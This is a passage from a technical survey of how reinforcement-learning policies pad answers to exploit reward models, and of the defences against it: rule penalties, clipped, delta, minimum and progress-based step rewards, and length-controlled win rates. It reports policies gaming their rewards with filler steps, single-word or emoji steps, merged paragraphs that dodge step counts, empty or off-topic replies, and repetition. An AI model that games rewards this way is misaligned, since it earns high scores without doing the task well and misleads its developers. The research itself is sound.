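In counselling, the proposer wrote rules against unrequested explanations of symptoms or techniques at steps 25, 57, 102, 162 and 177. The rules are worded differently, but a single paragraph on how breathing exercises calm the nervous system could plausibly break several of them. At 0.5 points each, overlapping rules could heavily penalise a useful explanation, despite the check for duplicates.

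### Retraining the reward model did not fix it

Baldo and colleagues tried correcting the counselling reward model itself, which might seem the better approach if Dynalize can identify what the model wrongly rewards. They took high-scoring replies that broke no rules and paired each with a rule-breaking reply to the same prompt. They added these roughly 15,000 new preference pairs to the original 30,000 or so and trained a new reward model.

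The new reward model's accuracy on the test set barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. As before, the benchmark score of a policy trained against it rose at first and then fell while the reward kept climbing. Adding Dynalize again gave better results than the new model alone.

The researchers report that most of the 15 rules discovered in this run differed from the first set. One described the opposite fault, replies of a word or two that ended a conversation without warmth. But several were familiar, including rules against restating the client's words, explaining the clinical rationale and asking several questions at once. The new pairs therefore did not remove all of the old padding, and new faults appeared.

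The benchmark score also declined without Dynalize in another experiment with longer conversations, where the policy wrote up to four replies to a simulated client. The reward model could see the earlier replies, so it could in principle have marked down a recurring phrase.

### What the method cannot do

Dynalize reacts to a habit only after it has appeared in several answers, by which time the policy has already begun to learn it. The judge also has to read every training answer, which adds computation to each step. Baldo and colleagues acknowledge both limits. They also note that they trained on one task at a time, whereas a general chat system has to handle many tasks, and what counts as filler differs between them.

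The rules also penalise individual uses of a phrase when the problem is how often it appears. Baldo and colleagues point out that opening one reply with "Okay" is harmless, but opening most replies that way is a problem. The judge is given only one reply and its conversation, so it has to penalise every "Okay" or none.

Finally, the penalties reflect the proposer's taste. The counselling reward model was trained on the preferences of psychologists, who may have had good reasons to prefer some of the explanations and reassurances that the proposer classed as inflation. The benchmark results suggest the proposer was right more often than not, but language models also rated the benchmark responses. Baldo and colleagues compared Dynalize only with training on the unpenalised reward model, so a plain length penalty might have produced part of the gain with much less computation.

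## Does paying for progress stop filler?

Most of the defences described so far lower the score of a padded answer. Progress weighting instead gives each step or turn credit for advancing the task, so filler should get no credit. It needs a score for every step, usually from a process reward model, and a rule for combining the scores.

Adding up the scores for each step rewards padding. Suppose a solution to a mathematics problem has three useful steps that score 0.9 each, for a total of 2.7. Ten filler steps at 0.5 raise the total to 7.7. Averaging the scores prevents this, but it fails if the filler scores higher than the useful steps. Ten filler steps at 0.95 raise the average from 0.90 to 0.94.

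| Solution | Sum | Average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three useful steps at 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| The same, with ten filler steps at 0.5 | 7.7 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| The same, with ten filler steps at 0.95 | 12.2 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

Filler can easily score well, because many process reward models judge whether a step is correct. Restating a correct result is also correct.

### Training on summed scores

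Gao, Xu and colleagues observed this kind of padding during training (*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, 2024). They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO on mathematics problems, rewarding correct final answers and adding a process reward model's score for every step. A correct answer added 5 points and each step added up to 1, so six steps scored at 0.9 added more than a correct answer.

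The step labels for the process reward model came from a larger model, which continued each partial solution eight times. If any continuation reached the right answer, the latest step counted as correct. Filler can pass this test because the larger model can ignore it and still reach the right answer.

Accuracy on the MATH benchmark fell from 24.9% to 11.2% after one pass through the training data. Solutions grew much longer and broke into many short steps. One sample began with vague steps such as "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, and ended with steps of a single word or emoji. Those last steps scored only 0.1 to 0.2 each, but the solution's total reward was about 146, which takes at least 140 steps even at the maximum score per step.

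Gao and colleagues then padded a correct solution by adding meaningless steps at the end, repeating a middle step, or repeating the final sentence, and compared each padded version's total reward with the original's. With a length penalty, which they describe as a constant deduction per step, the padded version still scored higher in all three tests. That can happen whenever filler scores more than the deduction. Length normalisation, which here divides the step scores by the number of steps, failed only when they repeated the final sentence many times. This is probably because a correct final sentence scores well, so repeating it raises the average, as in the example with filler at 0.95.

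### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues propose two corrections. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold η from each score and caps the result at zero:

reward for step k = min(score of step k − η, 0).

With η = 0.7, a useful step at 0.9 adds 0 to the reward and a filler step at 0.5 subtracts 0.2, so the ten filler steps lower the total by 2 points. Filler at 0.95 adds 0, so adding or removing it doesn't change the reward.

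The second correction, Delta, pays the difference between neighbouring scores. If a solution has K steps and r₁, r₂ and so on are their scores, the rewards are

- rₖ − rₖ₊₁ for every step before the second-to-last,
- rₖ for the second-to-last step,
- 0 for the last step, which the reward for a right answer already covers.

Adding these up from any step k makes all the later scores cancel:

(rₖ − rₖ₊₁) + (rₖ₊₁ − rₖ₊₂) + … + rₖ₋last = rₖ,

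where rₖ₋last stands for the score of the second-to-last step. The whole solution therefore earns the score of its first step, plus the reward for a right answer, however many steps it contains. Suppose the first three of four steps score 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. Delta pays −0.2, −0.1, 0.9 and 0, for a total of 0.6. Inserting ten filler steps at 0.5 before the last step leaves the total at 0.6.

Delta's reward is the current step's score minus the next step's, which is the reverse of a plain progress difference. A plain difference would give the second step 0.8 − 0.6 = +0.2 for improving the solution, and would give the first filler step 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4. Delta instead gives the step before the filler 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4 and doesn't penalise the filler. PPO credits each step with the rewards from that step onwards, so a filler step still gets credit for its own score of 0.5, while a final step gets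 none. Delta caps the total reward, but its formula can still give more credit for adding another step than for finishing.

Delta nevertheless made training stable. The table shows the model's accuracy on MATH when it always picked the most likely token and when it sampled tokens according to their probabilities.

| Reward | Most likely tokens | Sampled tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9% | 16.8% |
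| Right answers only | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| Right answers and summed step scores, after one pass | 11.2% | 14.7% |
| Right answers and Clip | 30.3% | 28.4% |
| Right answers and Delta | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| Right answers, Clip and Delta | 31.4% | 28.2% |

Clip and Delta prevented the collapse, but the step scores then added little to a reward that already checked the answer. Compared with rewarding right answers alone, adding step scores with both corrections changed accuracy by −0.4 to +0.9 points when the models always chose the most likely token, and by +0.4 to +1.8 points when they sampled tokens. These results cover six Qwen models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters.

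### Progress as a change in the chance of success

A step can be correct without being useful. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, therefore argue that a process reward should measure how much a step changes the chance of reaching the right answer:

progress = chance of success after the step − chance of success before it.

The estimated chance of success at each point in a solution is the fraction of a model's many completions from that point that succeed. If the model solves a problem 95% of the time, both from the question alone and after a step that restates the question, the restatement receives 0.95 under a reward for the chance of success but zero under a reward for progress, because it left that chance unchanged.

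Setlur and colleagues call the model that completes the solutions the prover. It should not be the policy itself, because standard training algorithms already compare each step's results with the policy's average, so adding the policy's own progress leaves the update unchanged. A very strong prover can recover from almost any step and a very weak one fails from every step, so in both cases useful steps show no progress. Setlur and colleagues find that the best provers are in between, and that a prover weaker than the policy can work.

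In mathematics experiments with Gemma 2 models, step-by-step search guided by predicted progress was more than 8% more accurate than ranking whole solutions with a model trained to predict correctness. In reinforcement learning, progress rewards improved accuracy by more than 6% over rewards from that kind of model and needed five to six times fewer samples. The experiments measured accuracy and efficiency, so the argument that progress rewards discourage padding depends on the formula.

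The estimates are also noisy. If the true chance of success is 60%, eight completions give an estimate with a standard error of about 17 percentage points. Filler shows zero progress on average, but any single filler step may appear to help or hurt.

### Why differences cannot pile up

Progress rewards are closely related to an older result. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied how to give a learning system extra rewards along the way without changing which behaviour is best. Their solution assigns each state s a number Φ(s), the potential, and adds

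γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text written so far.

Suppose γ = 1 and the potential is the chance of success, which rises from 0.3 to 0.6 after the first step, stays at 0.6 through a restatement, and reaches 0.9 after the last useful step. The rewards for the three steps are +0.3, 0 and +0.3. Ten restatements would each get zero. If the policy makes a mistake and then corrects it, the reward for the correction only cancels the penalty for the mistake.

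The proof that the best policy stays the same also requires the potential to be zero once the answer ends, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes. In the example, ending the answer then adds a reward of −0.9, and the progress rewards add up to −0.3. Every possible answer gets this same total, because only the starting potential remains. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that single steps in a loop can still earn positive rewards, but no policy can raise its total by repeating the loop. Ordinary per-step bonuses lack this protection, and *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that they can favour longer attempts or delay the end of a task.

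Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy under the original reward, so if a biased reward model makes a padded answer the best one, it stays the best after shaping. Shaping doesn't remove the existing incentive to pad, though it avoids adding a new one. This is true even when the potential is built from predictions of length. *Length Value Model* (2026) says that shaping with its length predictor does not directly reward short outputs.

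Practical training also departs from the theorem's conditions. *TACO* (2026), a method for training models to use tools, uses a potential difference as a reward but treats the theorem only as support for the reward's form, because GRPO rescales rewards within each group. Sources disagree on whether the potential may change during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping* states that the guarantee still holds if it does, while *Length Value Model* recommends a fixed potential. With a changing potential, the terms cancel only if the value subtracted on leaving a state equals the value added on arriving there.

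### Letting the worst step decide

Another way to stop scores from adding up is to use only the lowest one. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called PURE, which gives every step up to the worst one the lowest score in the solution and gives later steps zero. Adding a step can never raise the minimum, so the filler in the first table gains nothing at either score.

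In practice PURE uses a smooth approximation. It multiplies each score rᵢ by the weight

exp(−rᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ / T)

and adds up the results. As T approaches zero, all the weight moves to the lowest score. At T = 0.1, the setting used in training, ten filler steps at 0.95 still raise the combined score of three steps at 0.9 from 0.90 to 0.93. Good-looking filler can therefore still pay a little.

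The minimum rule still did much better than summing. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on summed scores, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the model's average on five mathematics benchmarks was around 30%, down from 39.5% before training. With the minimum rule, training remained stable for over 200 steps and the best checkpoint scored 49.3%, slightly more than the 48.3% from training on checked answers alone.

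At step 270, however, the process reward kept rising while the share of right answers fell sharply. The policy had begun to reply with phrases such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or with nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the process reward model, which scores each step without information about whether anything follows. The minimum rule does not prevent this, because an answer that stops immediately has no later step to lower its score. Giving the policy checked answers for about a tenth of the problems reduced the hacking and raised the average to 53.3%.

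Repetition could break training despite these checks. In a run on Qwen2.5-7B with doubled process rewards, long and highly repetitive solutions began to reach correct answers at step 361, and training collapsed within five updates. Withholding the reward from solutions flagged by a repetition measure did not help much, because the policy learned to repeat itself in ways the measure missed.

### Paying only for new gains

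If a reward credits improvements but doesn't penalise setbacks, the policy could also exploit it by repeatedly making its solution worse and then repairing it, earning reward for each repair. SWAP, the method in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), prevents this by rewarding only gains beyond the best earlier step.

SWAP cuts the reasoning into chunks of about 350 tokens. After each chunk, it calculates ℓₖ, the average log-probability per token that the model gives to the known correct answer, and pays

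Δₖ = max(0, ℓₖ − the highest earlier ℓ).

Suppose ℓ goes from −3 to −2, drops to −2.5, returns to −2 and then reaches −1. Rewarding every rise would give 1 + 0.5 + 1 = 2.5. SWAP gives 1 + 1 = 2, because the return to −2 only matches the earlier high. The total always equals the highest value reached minus the starting value, so extra chunks add nothing unless they set a new high.

Filler that receives no reward isn't penalised either, though, so SWAP adds a length penalty. When a correct solution is longer than the median correct solution in its group, the penalty grows with the excess and falls mainly on the chunks that made the least progress. The table shows average results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on six benchmarks in mathematics, science and coding.

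| Reward | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.3% | 9,988 |
| Right answers, with a penalty on the whole solution | 42.6% | 5,146 |
| Right answers and progress, no length penalty | 45.7% | 6,613 |
| Right answers and progress, penalty spread evenly | 46.3% | 5,499 |
| Right answers and progress, penalty on low-progress chunks | 46.5% | 4,367 |

Rewarding progress without a length penalty made solutions a third shorter, but some of that may come from reinforcement learning in general. On Qwen3-14B, ordinary GRPO with no progress reward shortened answers from 8,325 to 6,975 tokens. Targeting a length penalty at low-progress chunks removed another third of the tokens without lowering accuracy. Spreading the penalty evenly removed only about half as many.

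The researchers also checked whether Δ identifies useful text. They deleted one chunk from correct solutions and had the model write the rest again. Deleting a high-Δ chunk lowered accuracy by 11.6 percentage points, compared with 5.5 for a random chunk and 1.3 for a low-Δ one. This is better evidence than a reduction in length because it tests directly whether the solution needed the text. But the method depends on knowing the correct answer.

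### When the step scores favour length

These rules limit how scores accumulate, but they can't correct a score that is too high for long text. In *PAPO*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on a language model's judgements of whole mathematics solutions. The judge had a reference solution and gave 0 for fatally flawed reasoning, 0.5 for minor faults and 1 for fully correct reasoning. The policy still learned to pad, even though there were no step scores to accumulate.

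Accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, rose to 44.0% by step 300. Solutions then quickly became longer because verbose ones earned higher rewards, while accuracy stopped improving. After step 600, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps as the reward reached its maximum. By then the policy was writing memorised filler unrelated to the question.

Tan and colleagues fix this by keeping two advantages separate. One compares all the answers in a group on correctness. The other compares the reasoning of the correct answers only, so a long wrong solution can no longer gain from a judge that scores its reasoning too highly. Peak accuracy on OlympiadBench was 51.3%, compared with 46.3% for training on correctness alone. PAPO has no separate correction for a judge that gives higher scores to wordier correct solutions.

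Process reward models can show the same bias within a single step. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CoLD*, lengthened steps by duplicating them or by having a language model rewrite them in more words with the same meaning. The longer versions consistently scored higher. Rewarding the change in score from one step to the next reduces the effect of this bias, because if a long step gains 0.1 from its length, the reward for a following step of ordinary length falls by 0.1. Any bias in the last step's score remains, since no later step cancels it.

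CoLD corrects the process reward model's scores with a length penalty and a second, jointly trained model that predicts the part of the score due to length. In a best-of-16 test on solutions from Llama-3-70B-Instruct, accuracy on MATH500 rose from 44.8% to 49.2%, and the average length of the chosen solutions fell from 556 to 313. The length penalty alone reduced the length only to 495 and left accuracy at 44.8%. For solutions from two weaker models, accuracy on MATH500 rose by only 0.2 to 1.0 points. Zheng and colleagues describe a test set in which half of the candidates are artificially lengthened copies, which makes a shorter equivalent easier to find than in ordinary use.

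### Merging steps to evade a count

Defences that work on steps also depend on how the text is divided into steps. Step Pruner, introduced in *Beyond Token Length* (Wu, Cao and colleagues, 2025), counts each paragraph as a step. For each problem, it takes the correct solution with the fewest paragraphs as the baseline and deducts 0.01 for every paragraph beyond that number. It skips problems where every sampled solution is wrong.

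With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, solutions to MATH500 problems shrank from 4,053 to 1,353 tokens, while accuracy stayed at about 92%. On AIME 2024, they shrank from 14,839 to 4,502 tokens, and accuracy fell from 53.3% to 50.0%, a difference of one problem out of 30.

At first the policy removed unnecessary paragraphs. Later it began merging several steps into one paragraph, which lowered the step count without shortening the text. Wu and colleagues stop training when the total length stops falling. This limits the merging, but the policy still has an incentive to do it. When the deduction was ten times as large, the merging began early. Cheng and colleagues saw similar behaviour in an early version of PURE that penalised solutions with more steps, where the policy put everything into a single, very long step.

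Counting tokens avoids this loophole, but it did worse in the comparison by Wu and colleagues. Accuracy on MATH500 fell to 64.2%, with solutions averaging 598 tokens. The penalty was 0.001 per token, so a thousand extra tokens cancelled the reward for a right answer, and a smaller penalty might have kept more of the reasoning. SWAP's chunks of roughly equal length also avoid the loophole, because merging paragraphs barely changes the number of chunks.

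### What counts as progress in a conversation?

All of these training experiments used mathematics problems, and so did CoLD's tests. Some of the trained models also did well on science or coding questions, but those also have checkable answers. FaithRL, described in the previous section, extended step rewards to questions about a supplied text, and it still needed two penalties for repetition. These results do not establish that progress rewards stop padding in open-ended chat.

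Some conversations do have a known right answer. Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, train models not to abandon a correct answer when the user objects, or to accept a user's false claim. Their progress reward for a reasoning step is

uncertainty about the answer before the step − uncertainty after it,

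where entropy measures the uncertainty. A step that merely restates the objection should leave the uncertainty unchanged and earn nothing. Becoming more certain is not the same as getting closer to the truth, however, so they also reward a correct final answer. They report improvements in truthfulness of 31.9% to 46.4% across several models, but their target was sycophancy rather than padding.

*TACO* scores a trial answer at two points in a tool-use task and rewards the difference as progress. The same method could apply to turns in a chat, but something has to score the trial answers. When no checker exists, the obvious candidate is the reward model, which brings back the original bias.

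The three replies about stale bread show why. If the reward model scores the concise advice at 2.0 and the padded version at 2.4, a progress reward based on those scores counts the introduction and summary as 0.4 points of progress. Dividing the 0.4 among the sentences doesn't change the total, so the padded reply still scores higher. A better measure would be how much each part improves the user's chance of keeping the bread fresh. The summary would probably add nothing, and the warning about the refrigerator might add a good deal, but estimating that chance requires a model of what the user knows and will do.

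An early proposal avoids the question of usefulness by measuring novelty. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation* (2016), Jiwei Li and colleagues reward information flow, which they calculate from the similarity between two consecutive turns by the same speaker:

reward = −log(cosine similarity of the two turns).

A turn with a similarity of 0.9 earns about 0.11 and one with a similarity of 0.5 earns 0.69, so repeating the last turn in other words earns little. But any change of subject earns more, and so would the unrequested facts about Jupiter in the earlier example if they came in a new turn. To limit this, the researchers added a reward for coherence with the preceding conversation. They also treated longer simulated conversations as a sign of success, which suits small talk but not a user who wants a quick answer.

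*CollabLLM* (2025) instead scores a reply by how the conversation turns out afterwards. It simulates several continuations after each candidate reply, with a language model playing the user. All the candidates start from the same conversation, so comparing their outcomes is the same as comparing their progress. A short clarifying question can therefore score higher than a long guess, even though the question solves nothing by itself. In a study with 201 people, the method raised user satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time they spent by 10.4%.

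Even here, the conversation's score combines task success, a language model's rating of how well the system interacts, and a penalty for the number of tokens. Some of the gains may therefore come from the length penalty rather than from looking ahead. A simulated user may also tolerate padding that would annoy a person, since reading a long reply takes it no effort.

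## How can one tell whether padding was removed or replaced by another fault?

A defence against padding has worked only if the shorter answers are at least as good as the longer ones. This is hard to check because many judges favour long answers and a policy that stops padding may develop a fault that nobody measured.

### Estimating a win rate at equal length

AlpacaEval, the source of the length-controlled win rates in earlier sections, has 805 instructions. For each one, a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answer with a fixed baseline answer, also from GPT-4 Turbo, and gives the probability that the model's answer is better. The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities.

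Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimate what the win rate would have been if the two answers had always been equally long. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

P(model wins) = σ(m + c × tanh(d / s) + h).

The term m is the model's overall advantage over the opponent, and h adjusts for the difficulty of the instruction. The variable d is the difference in length, s is its standard deviation, and c measures how strongly length affects this model's results. The tanh function levels off, so a very large difference in length has little more effect than a large one. The length-controlled win rate is the average of σ(m + h) over all instructions, with the length term set to zero.

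Suppose a model has a 60% chance of winning on some instruction, its answer is one standard deviation longer than the opponent's, and c = 0.5. A 60% chance corresponds to 0.405 inside σ, and the length term accounts for 0.5 × tanh(1) = 0.381 of that. Removing the length term leaves 0.024, which lowers the chance of winning to 51%.

Dubois and colleagues tested the adjustment by asking the same models for concise, ordinary and detailed answers. Each cell gives the raw win rate, then the length-controlled win rate.

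| Model | Concise | Ordinary | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% → 41.9% | 50.0% → 50.0% | 64.3% → 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% → 18.2% | 15.7% → 25.3% | 24.4% → 30.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% → 23.0% | 18.3% → 23.7% | 24.6% → 23.2% |

The adjustment removed nearly all of the effect for Mixtral and much of it for GPT-4 Turbo, but Claude 2.1 still gained five points from a request for detail. Some of the remaining gain may be deserved, since a detailed answer can contain more useful information.

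Adjusting the ranking also raised its rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although the difference fell just short of conventional significance (p = 0.07). The closer match suggests that length affected the raw win rate more than it affected the votes. It doesn't prove that length deserves no credit, because Arena voters may favour length too.

A developer can still exploit the regression. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, keeping only good answers that were about as long as the opponent's. The regression then attributed the losses to the answers being short and predicted a high win rate at equal length. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled one was 25.9%. Limiting the size of c reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure.

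They also tried simpler adjustments. Dividing the win rate by a function of the difference in length gave a correlation of 0.96 with the Arena. Averaging separately over the instructions where the model's answer was longer and where it was shorter gave 0.95, but with this method the truncation trick raised the score by 40.8 points.

### Style control and credit for useful length

Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang applied a similar idea to Chatbot Arena's human votes in 2024. Their method, style control, adds terms for features such as length to the Bradley–Terry model:

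P(A beats B) = σ(strength of A − strength of B + Σ c × difference in style).

The leaderboard then ranks models by strength alone. According to Lamparth and colleagues, controlling for length substantially changed the ranking, and length influenced the votes more than any other style factor.

Both methods can score a long answer too low when its content justifies its length, as with reply C in the bread example. If a model's longer answers are longer mainly because they contain more useful content, the length coefficient includes part of that content's value. In the calculation above, if half of the length term reflected useful content, the fair chance of winning would be 55%, not 51%. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the user wants a comparison at equal length.

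A length-controlled win rate estimates how often a model would win if its answers were the same length as its opponent's, while the raw win rate describes the answers people would actually receive. One can rise while the other falls, as *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) shows. It compares DPO results when two reward models, GRM and FsfairX, choose the preference pairs with and without the fixed length penalty and the local regression described earlier. Each cell gives the length-controlled win rate, then the raw one.

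| Policy and reward model | Original scores | Fixed penalty | Local regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, GRM | 37.5%, 47.5% | 44.5%, 40.2% | 39.8%, 47.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, FsfairX | 37.8%, 49.7% | 44.0%, 46.9% | 43.1%, 47.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B, GRM | 58.8%, 57.2% | 61.5%, 50.0% | 59.9%, 55.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B, FsfairX | 55.3%, 58.6% | 61.0%, 54.6% | 60.6%, 51.3% |

Correcting for length raised the length-controlled win rate in all eight comparisons and lowered the raw win rate in seven. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that the corrections penalised long answers more than necessary. The judge's bias towards long answers could also explain the lower raw win rates. Human comparisons of answers of similar length, like those in the *ODIN* study, would help distinguish the two explanations.

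Length-controlled AlpacaEval was still in regular use in 2026, when both Shinoda and colleagues and Lamparth and colleagues relied on it. Shinoda and colleagues kept GPT-4 Turbo as opponent and judge, so their win rates reflect the preferences of a much older model. The benchmark's length control is also incomplete. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which changing only the requested length moved one model's length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29%.

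### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

A fair win rate is still a single number, and it can miss a specific new fault. Lamparth and colleagues looked for such faults after training with a length penalty. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps, using scores from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and prompts from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset. The training reward was

r(x, y) − λ × (tokens in y) / 100,

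with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. They repeated each setting with four random seeds, for twelve runs in total.

They then tested each policy on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and open questions from TriviaQA. On TriviaQA, the policy also had to output a probability that its answer was right. The calibration error measures the gap between these probabilities and actual accuracy.

| Measure | Starting model | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
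|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Open-question accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

With the stronger penalty, answers were 17% shorter than without one, but the policy got far more open questions wrong, and its stated confidence rose slightly. That confidence also predicted less well which answers were right. Training without the penalty caused none of these changes, so the penalty was responsible. Multiple-choice accuracy did not fall, so a developer who checked only that and length would have concluded that the penalty worked.

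Lamparth and colleagues interpret the result as bias substitution. Reward models tend to give hedged answers lower scores. *One Bias After Another* found that the accuracy of five reward models fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer began with an expression of doubt. Hedges also take up tokens, so under a length penalty, dropping them raises the policy's reward for two reasons.

The figures are better evidence that the penalty did harm than that this explanation is correct. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points, mainly because the policy made more mistakes without lowering its stated confidence. Lower accuracy accounted for 15 of the 19 extra points, and higher confidence for the other 4. Lamparth and colleagues didn't test whether the reward model favoured confident wording in the trained policy's own answers, or whether the policy refused more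 questions.

There was also little padding for the penalty to remove. Training capped answers at 256 tokens, and without a penalty the average grew by only 12 tokens. Setting λ = 4 roughly cancelled that growth, and its effects on accuracy and confidence were not clearly distinguishable from chance. The clear harm came at λ = 8, which pushed answers well below their original length. Lamparth and colleagues attribute the weaker result at λ = 4 to having only four seeds. Another possible explanation is that the penalty does much damage only when it is excessive.

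Results varied across seeds at λ = 8, where the 95% interval for open-question accuracy ran from 29% to 52%. The experiment used one small policy, one reward model and one training dataset. It shows that a length penalty can cause this kind of harm, but not how often it does so in larger systems.

Other evidence suggests that the new fault depends on the setting. Miao and colleagues (2025) used a length penalty with PPO on three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The win rate still fell late in training, and the remaining fault was excessive caution, almost the opposite of overconfidence. Miao and colleagues described the caution from examples and did not compare how often it occurred with and without the penalty.

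Lamparth and colleagues also expected that the penalty might increase sycophancy. They examined 14,375 answers from eight models to people who described a conflict in which Reddit users had judged them to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were 125 characters shorter on average, after adjusting for the model and the prompt, so a reward for brevity could favour agreement. In the GRPO runs, however, the penalty had no significant effect on how often the policy changed its answer when a user objected.

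### The possible outcomes of a correction

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing the policies trained before and after it. They check for changes in true quality and in any other spurious feature, meaning a surface feature that doesn't itself affect quality.

| True quality | No other spurious feature changes | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
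| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The λ = 8 runs count as harmful substitution when we use open-question accuracy as a proxy for true quality and stated confidence as the other feature.

A correction can also move from one cell to another if developers estimate it from different data. For example, a length adjustment based on human labels may differ from one based on a language model's labels, because length correlates with different traits in each set of labels.

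### Why a fixed test set can miss the difference

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answer pairs. Even before any training, the overall score can hide large changes on particular kinds of pairs. On RM-Bench, Shinoda and colleagues found that local regression left FsfairX's overall accuracy at 71.3%, but accuracy fell from 88.4% to 59.6% on pairs where the better answer had the more elaborate style and rose from 49.8% to 80.1% on pairs where the worse answer had it.

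More detailed reporting would solve that problem. But Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on the fixed answers can solve a deeper problem, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer.

The proof uses three features, called here length, confidence and accuracy. True quality depends only on accuracy, but the original reward model adds up all three. The correction removes length, leaving confidence plus accuracy. The three features are unrelated on the fixed test set, so the correction appears to remove length without changing anything else.

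Developers then use this reward model to train four different starting models. They differ only in which features tend to occur together in their answers. When the features follow normal distributions, the covariance rule from earlier is exact. Removing length from the reward therefore changes the average of any other feature by

−Cov(feature, length) / β.

With β = 1 and each feature measured in standard deviations, the four cases are as follows.

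| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Removing a reward for length improves accuracy if the starting model's longer answers tend to be less accurate, and reduces it if they tend to be more accurate. The reward model, the correction and the test answers are the same in either case, so the test scores are also the same and can't be used to tell whether the correction helps or hurts.

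The third row doesn't fit the ordinary meaning of substitution, because confidence falls there. Lamparth and colleagues count a change in either direction as substitution. Changing the correlation between length and confidence from 0.5 to −0.5 makes confidence rise instead, and the proof still works, so the mismatch is a weakness of the example, not the theorem.

The theorem depends on the test answers coming from somewhere other than the starting model. If the starting model wrote them and β is known, a tester can weight each answer in proportion to exp(r / β) and estimate what training would produce. Lamparth and colleagues accept this exception but note that the estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers the starting model rarely writes.

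The theorem also shows only that a fixed test can mislead, not that it usually does. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), cited by Lamparth and colleagues, trained policies against ten reward models of varying quality. Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with results under best-of-N and 0.61 under PPO. Fixed tests are therefore useful, but reward models with similar accuracy still produced quite different policies.

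### Pooled and same-prompt correlations

Lamparth and colleagues found a mismatch of this kind when they re-tested two published corrections: the local regression of Huang and colleagues, and the method in *One Bias After Another*, which removes a verbosity direction. They applied both to five reward models, then had each model choose the best of 64 answers by Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to each prompt.

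Local regression worked as designed across all AlpacaEval answers taken together, reducing the average strength of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N only compares answers to the same prompt, and among those answers the average strength rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116.

Both can happen in an example with two prompts. Each prompt has a shorter and a longer answer, and the correction subtracts the straight line that best fits all four scores.

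| Prompt | Length | Score | Value of the line | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple question | 100 | 1.0 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| Simple question | 200 | 1.2 | 1.68 | −0.48 |
| Request for a guide | 300 | 3.0 | 2.52 | 0.48 |
| Request for a guide | 400 | 3.2 | 3.36 | −0.16 |

Before the correction, the longer answer to each prompt scores 0.2 points higher. The fitted line is much steeper, at 0.84 points per 100 tokens, because the guide has both longer answers and higher scores. Subtracting the line brings the pooled correlation between length and score to exactly zero. But the shorter answer to each prompt now scores 0.64 points higher, so the correction has replaced a small preference for length with a larger preference for brevity.

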